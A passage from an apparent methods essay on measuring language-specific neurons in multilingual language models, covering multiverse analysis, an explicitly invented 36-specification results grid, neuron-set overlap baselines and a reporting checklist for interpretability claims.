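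For language neurons, the specificity rule requires a double dissociation, which only five of the 17 models showed with gradient×activation. To create the made-up languages, a researcher could split the English sentences at random into two groups, treat each group as a language and run the whole procedure. Clear selectivity on new sentences would point to an error, such as selecting and testing neurons on the same text.

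The rule on comparable units is the hardest to satisfy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that scaling a vector does not guarantee the same effect in every model. Interventions of equal size may also disrupt the two languages by different amounts.

### How far defensible choices can move a result

A study can follow all four rules and still report only one of many reasonable analyses. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the choice of analysis matters for circuits, which are sets of connections that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. The circuits came from GPT-2 small as it completed sentences with the right person's name. Mahale varied seven analysis choices, including the attribution method, the ablation type and the random seed, and took every option from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about where in the model the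 behaviour happens and how widely it is spread.

Of 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. Two specifications picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common claim (41% of claims) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it in late layers.

Fixing any single choice reduced disagreement only modestly. The metric used to evaluate circuits mattered most, and fixing it lowered disagreement to 59%. But comparing only circuits of equal size lowered it to 27%, versus 42% for random circuits of matching size. The 27% figure is low partly because all the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim. At each smaller size, disagreement was between 34% and 58%. Language studies can at least control size directly, by using the same size for both languages.

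Mahale tested one model on one task and had not yet run a planned replication on a second model. The percentages may therefore not apply to language neurons, but they make it hard to assume that two reasonable analyses will agree.

Changing only the intervention can reverse a finding. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested explanations that mark the words behind a model's decision. They kept the marked words and either deleted the other words or replaced them with words from other texts. An explanation's win rate is how often its marked words preserved the decision better than random words did. In 5 of 28 combinations of model and English dataset, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across 55%, the researchers' threshold for positive evidence. In the largest change, it fell from 86% to 43%.

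Basu and Chakraborty's results also show that comparing languages on unrelated texts can mislead. With GPT-2, explanations had a win rate of 16% on French reviews and 52% on German ones. When they translated the same English reviews into both languages, the rates were 38% for French and 34% for German, so the German advantage disappeared. They therefore decline to rank languages.

Results can also depend on a choice that the method's name doesn't specify. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, checked whether a word and its translation get similar importance scores. One of their methods multiplies each number in a word's vector by its gradient, which gives hundreds of values per word. When they averaged these values, the scores for English and four other languages had a correlation of 0.06. When they took the square root of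 the sum of squares instead, the correlation was 0.72. With this second formula, the correlations for all four gradient-based methods they tested were between 0.56 and 0.73, so how they combined the values mattered more than which gradient method they used. Positive and negative values can cancel in an average but not in a sum of squares. The same cancellation can happen when language studies average gradient×activation over tokens.

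### A grid of 36 specifications

Multiverse analysis handles such choices by running every defensible combination and reporting all the results. A specification curve sorts these estimates from lowest to highest and marks below each one the choices that produced it. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) traces these methods to work by Steegen and colleagues and by Simonsohn and colleagues. It stresses that all the combinations must estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones.

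For Chinese and English neurons, a small grid could have these options:

- **Score:** gradient×activation, difference in mean activation, or average precision.
- **Ablation:** set the neurons to zero, or to their average in the other language.
- **Budget:** 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of all neurons for each language.
- **Unit:** nats per token, or nats per sentence on parallel text.

This makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 specifications. The budgets are within the range that Wu and colleagues tested. Other studies use larger budgets. Gurgurov and colleagues, for example, selected between 1% and 5% of neurons, though for 21 languages combined.

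Each option in the grid needs a full definition. For example, *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) points out that Kojima and colleagues' average-precision method leaves unclear how many neurons to take from the top and the bottom of the ranking. The grid could take half from each end. The grid leaves out LAPE because LAPE's activity filter may let through too few neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE found 61 English neurons, while a budget of 0.1% requires 459.

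The table shows invented asymmetries with 95% intervals from the paired bootstrap. Positive values mean more damage to Chinese than to English. The Chinese test sentences average 15 tokens and their English translations 10. In the first row, the two ablations together do 3.0 nats of damage per token to Chinese and 1.0 to English, so the asymmetry is 2.0 nats per token. Per sentence, the damage is 45 nats for Chinese and 10 for English, so the asymmetry is 35.

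| Score | Ablation | Budget | Nats per token | Nats per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×activation | Zero | 0.1% | +2.0 (1.2 to 2.8) | +35 (23 to 47) |
| Gradient×activation | Zero | 0.5% | +2.5 (1.5 to 3.5) | +50 (34 to 66) |
| Gradient×activation | Zero | 1% | +2.0 (0.8 to 3.2) | +50 (30 to 70) |
| Gradient×activation | Other language | 0.1% | +0.8 (0.2 to 1.4) | +18 (9 to 27) |
| Gradient×activation | Other language | 0.5% | +1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) | +27 (14 to 40) |
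| Gradient×activation | Other language | 1% | +0.6 (−0.4 to 1.6) | +28 (12 to 44) |
| Mean difference | Zero | 0.1% | +0.2 (−0.1 to 0.5) | +5 (1 to 9) |
| Mean difference | Zero | 0.5% | +0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) | +7 (−1 to 15) |
| Mean difference | Zero | 1% | −0.2 (−0.9 to 0.5) | +7 (−4 to 18) |
| Mean difference | Other language | 0.1% | −0.6 (−1.0 to −0.2) | −3 (−9 to 3) |
| Mean difference | Other language | 0.5% | −1.0 (−1.6 to −0.4) | −4 (−13 to 5) |
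| Mean difference | Other language | 1% | −1.2 (−2.0 to −0.4) | −2 (−14 to 10) |
| Average precision | Zero | 0.1% | +0.2 (−0.1 to 0.5) | +4 (1 to 7) |
| Average precision | Zero | 0.5% | +0.4 (0.1 to 0.7) | +9 (4 to 14) |
| Average precision | Zero | 1% | +0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) | +9 (−1 to 19) |
| Average precision | Other language | 0.1% | −0.4 (−0.7 to −0.1) | −1 (−6 to 4) |
| Average precision | Other language | 0.5% | −0.6 (−1.1 to −0.1) | +1 (−8 to 10) |
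| Average precision | Other language | 1% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.1) | +3 (−9 to 15) |

With gradient×activation, all 12 results favour Chinese, and 11 of the intervals exclude zero. The other two scores give less consistent results. When the researcher sets the neurons to their average in the other language, all six per-token results clearly favour English, but none of the six per-sentence results does. Per-token and per-sentence results can't share an axis, so a specification curve would need a separate panel for each.

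Mahale's measure of disagreement shows which choice matters most. First sort the results into clearly Chinese, clearly English and unclear. If n is the number of results in a group and N is the total, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where the sum covers the three groups. This is the chance that two different specifications give different verdicts. Here 15 results clearly favour Chinese, 6 clearly favour English and 15 are unclear, so the flip rate is 64%. Among pairs that use the same score, it drops to 46%. Fixing the ablation type or the unit lowers it only to about 61% or 62%, and fixing the budget doesn't lower it at all. In this grid, the score is therefore the choice that most needs a defence.

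### Why the 36 results are not votes

Chinese comes out ahead in 25 of the 36 specifications. The specifications are not independent, so the p-value of about 0.03 that a sign test would give is not valid.

The 36 results are far from independent. They come from only 18 damage tables, each expressed in two units. The neurons in the 0.1% set are also in the 0.5% and 1% sets, and every specification uses the same model and the same test sentences. One unusual sentence could shift all 36 results in the same direction. Mahale therefore calculates no p-values across specifications, and Saraceno and Calcagnì do not treat specifications as a random sample.

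The count also depends on which options the researcher included. Adding integrated gradients, for example, might produce 12 more results that agree with gradient×activation. The Chinese share would then rise from 25 of 36 (69%) to 37 of 48 (77%), though the added results would provide hardly any new evidence. Dropping the per-sentence results from the original 36 would instead lower the share to 11 of 18 (61%).

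Missing results can bias the count too. More than half of Mahale's specifications produced no circuit. One of the four metrics lost less than 1% of its specifications and another lost 78%, so the first supplied 52% of the surviving results instead of the planned 25%. A language study should list any specification that failed or could not fill its budget.

A better approach is to draw one set of bootstrap samples and use it for every specification. The researcher can then calculate an interval for the difference between any two specifications, such as gradient×activation and average precision at the same budget.

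### Overlap between the selected sets

Two scores can give different results for a language because they select different neurons, so a study should also report how much their sets overlap, compared with the overlap expected by chance. A 1% set contains about 4,588 of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 feed-forward neurons. Each neuron in one random set of this size has a 1% chance of being in another, so two such sets share about 46 neurons on average (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.005), and usually between 33 and 59.

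The baseline is higher if both scores select neurons mostly from the same layers. Two random sets of this size drawn from the same eight layers would share about 184 neurons. To account for this, the baseline can be calculated by multiplying together the numbers of neurons that the two scores select in each layer, dividing by the layer's 14,336 neurons, and adding up the results over all layers.

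In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons in this model and the new score selected 2,972, with 989 in common. That overlap is about 33 times the 30 or so neurons expected by chance if layers are ignored, but the Jaccard similarity is only 0.15. A study should give the raw counts, because "far above chance" and "mostly different neurons" are both accurate descriptions of this result.

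The neurons that two scores both select may be the best candidates for language-specific neurons. On Wikipedia text, ablating them one language at a time caused an average of 0.27 nats of damage to their own language and 0.001 to the others. Ablating the neurons that only LAPE selected caused less damage to their own language and about 20 times as much to the others.

However, two methods can select mostly different neurons and still lead to the same conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used RelP and a version of integrated gradients to look for the neurons behind six tasks, such as addition and answering science questions, in five models. The two methods' neuron sets for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.16, which means that sets of equal size would share about 28% of their neurons. The match was much closer in Yao and colleagues' study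 of verb agreement, where the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons.

Even so, both methods supported the same conclusion about specificity. With integrated gradients, ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 29 points more than ablating another task's neurons did. With RelP, the difference was 27 points. Measuring overlap therefore can't replace the damage table. Two scores could also select mostly the same neurons and still lead to different conclusions if a few neurons with large effects were in only one set.

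Li and Subramani also checked whether the same neurons mattered from one example to the next. They took the top 10% of neurons for each example and kept those that appeared in at least half of a task's examples. These made up about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. For whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the figure was 78% or 89%, depending on the method. But ablating the heads and blocks selected for a task did little or no more damage to that task than ablating those selected for another task. Researchers studying language-specific neurons could run the same check across sentences. If few neurons recur, "the Chinese neurons" may describe an average over sentences that each use largely different neurons.

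### When pooling makes a sound finding look fragile

If a large grid of methods includes poor ones, or ones that answer another question, a sound result may look unstable. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) gives an example from sociology, the wage advantage of union members. The pooled results looked fragile, with one in five estimates negative. Much depends on whether to control for a worker's occupation and industry. If they influence both union membership and pay, the analysis should control for them. But if union membership raises pay partly by changing a worker's occupation, controlling for occupation removes part of the effect being measured.

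Okubo listed seven possible sets of causal assumptions and looked only at the analyses that each allows. Six gave a positive and statistically significant advantage, and the seventh allowed no valid analysis with the available data. The finding had looked fragile because analyses that belong to different assumptions were mixed. Separating them did not strengthen a well-known claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, which stayed weak under every set of assumptions Okubo tried. Mixing analyses can also make a finding look more robust than it is. Simulated results passed the usual robustness tests even though they combined incompatible assumptions whose effects differed by a factor of five.

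Language studies similarly mix questions when they pool scores that measure how neurons fire with scores that estimate whether the model needs them. A researcher who asks which neurons fire mainly for Chinese should use an activation-based score as the primary one, with other activation-based scores as alternatives. If the question is which neurons the model needs, the primary score should be one that estimates effects, such as gradient×activation, with integrated gradients or a different comparison value as alternatives. The researcher should report the results for each question separately. In the invented grid, the Chinese advantage holds in nearly all the gradient×activation results, but this isn't visible in the pooled flip rate of 64%.

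Activation-based scores are still relevant to whether a model needs particular neurons, because ablation tests this however the neurons were found. Suppose gradient×activation finds no selective English neurons, but average precision finds some that pass every control on new text. The model then has selective English neurons that the first method missed. One good search can therefore show that such neurons exist, but a claim that English has none, or that its neurons are less selective than Chinese ones, must hold under every reasonable search method.

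Even when choosing options carefully, a researcher can keep narrowing the grid until it gives the preferred answer. Okubo describes a dispute in political science in which Katrin Auspurg's criteria left only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications. Her critics replied that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested". The grid above has the same problem. Many English neurons already sit near or below zero on English text, which is a good argument against setting neurons to zero. But leaving out the specifications that do so would turn a lead for Chinese, 15 clear results to 6, into a narrow lead for English, 6 to 5.

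The best protection is to write down the primary specification, the alternatives and a reason for each before running the tests. Mahale did this publicly and drafted an abstract in advance for each of the two possible outcomes. Researchers who think of a good objection later can still use it, as long as they report the results with and without the disputed options.

### A checklist and three model sentences

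Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they recommend keeping guidelines minimal. This checklist covers what a reader needs to judge a claim about two languages.

1. State whether the question is about firing or need, and name the primary specification.
2. Give the full formula for each score, including the comparison value, the treatment of signs and the order of averaging.
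3. Describe the texts, and select and test neurons on separate sentences. Use parallel text for testing.
4. Report the number of neurons for each language and layer, at several equal budgets.
5. Say what value replaces each activation, and test at least one alternative.
6. Publish all four damage figures for every specification, in at least two units.
7. Give the sign, size and interval of the asymmetry, and keep sentence pairs together when calculating the interval.
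8. Compare with many random sets from the same layers.
9. Report the overlap between scores as raw counts, next to the overlap expected by chance.
10. List every specification, including those that failed, and say which ones the plan included before testing began.
11. Test the difference between methods directly before claiming that an asymmetry reverses.
12. Release the code, the sentences and the selected neurons.

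The wording should match the strength of the claim. These model sentences continue the invented example.

| Claim | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Existence | "Setting the top 0.1% of Chinese neurons by gradient×activation to zero raised the loss on new sentences by 2.6 nats per token more in Chinese than in English (95% interval 2.0 to 3.2); none of 100 random sets from the same layers showed a difference above 0.1." |
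| Interaction | "The interaction was positive in all 36 specifications, with every interval above zero, so the ablations on the whole hurt their own language more; measured per token, both selectivities were positive in only 13 of the 18 damage tables." |
| Direction | "Chinese neurons were more selective than English neurons under gradient×activation (asymmetry +2.0 nats per token, 95% interval 1.2 to 2.8, and positive in all 12 specifications), but the two activation-based scores gave no consistent direction: 4 of their 24 specifications clearly favoured Chinese, 6 clearly favoured English and 14 were unclear." |
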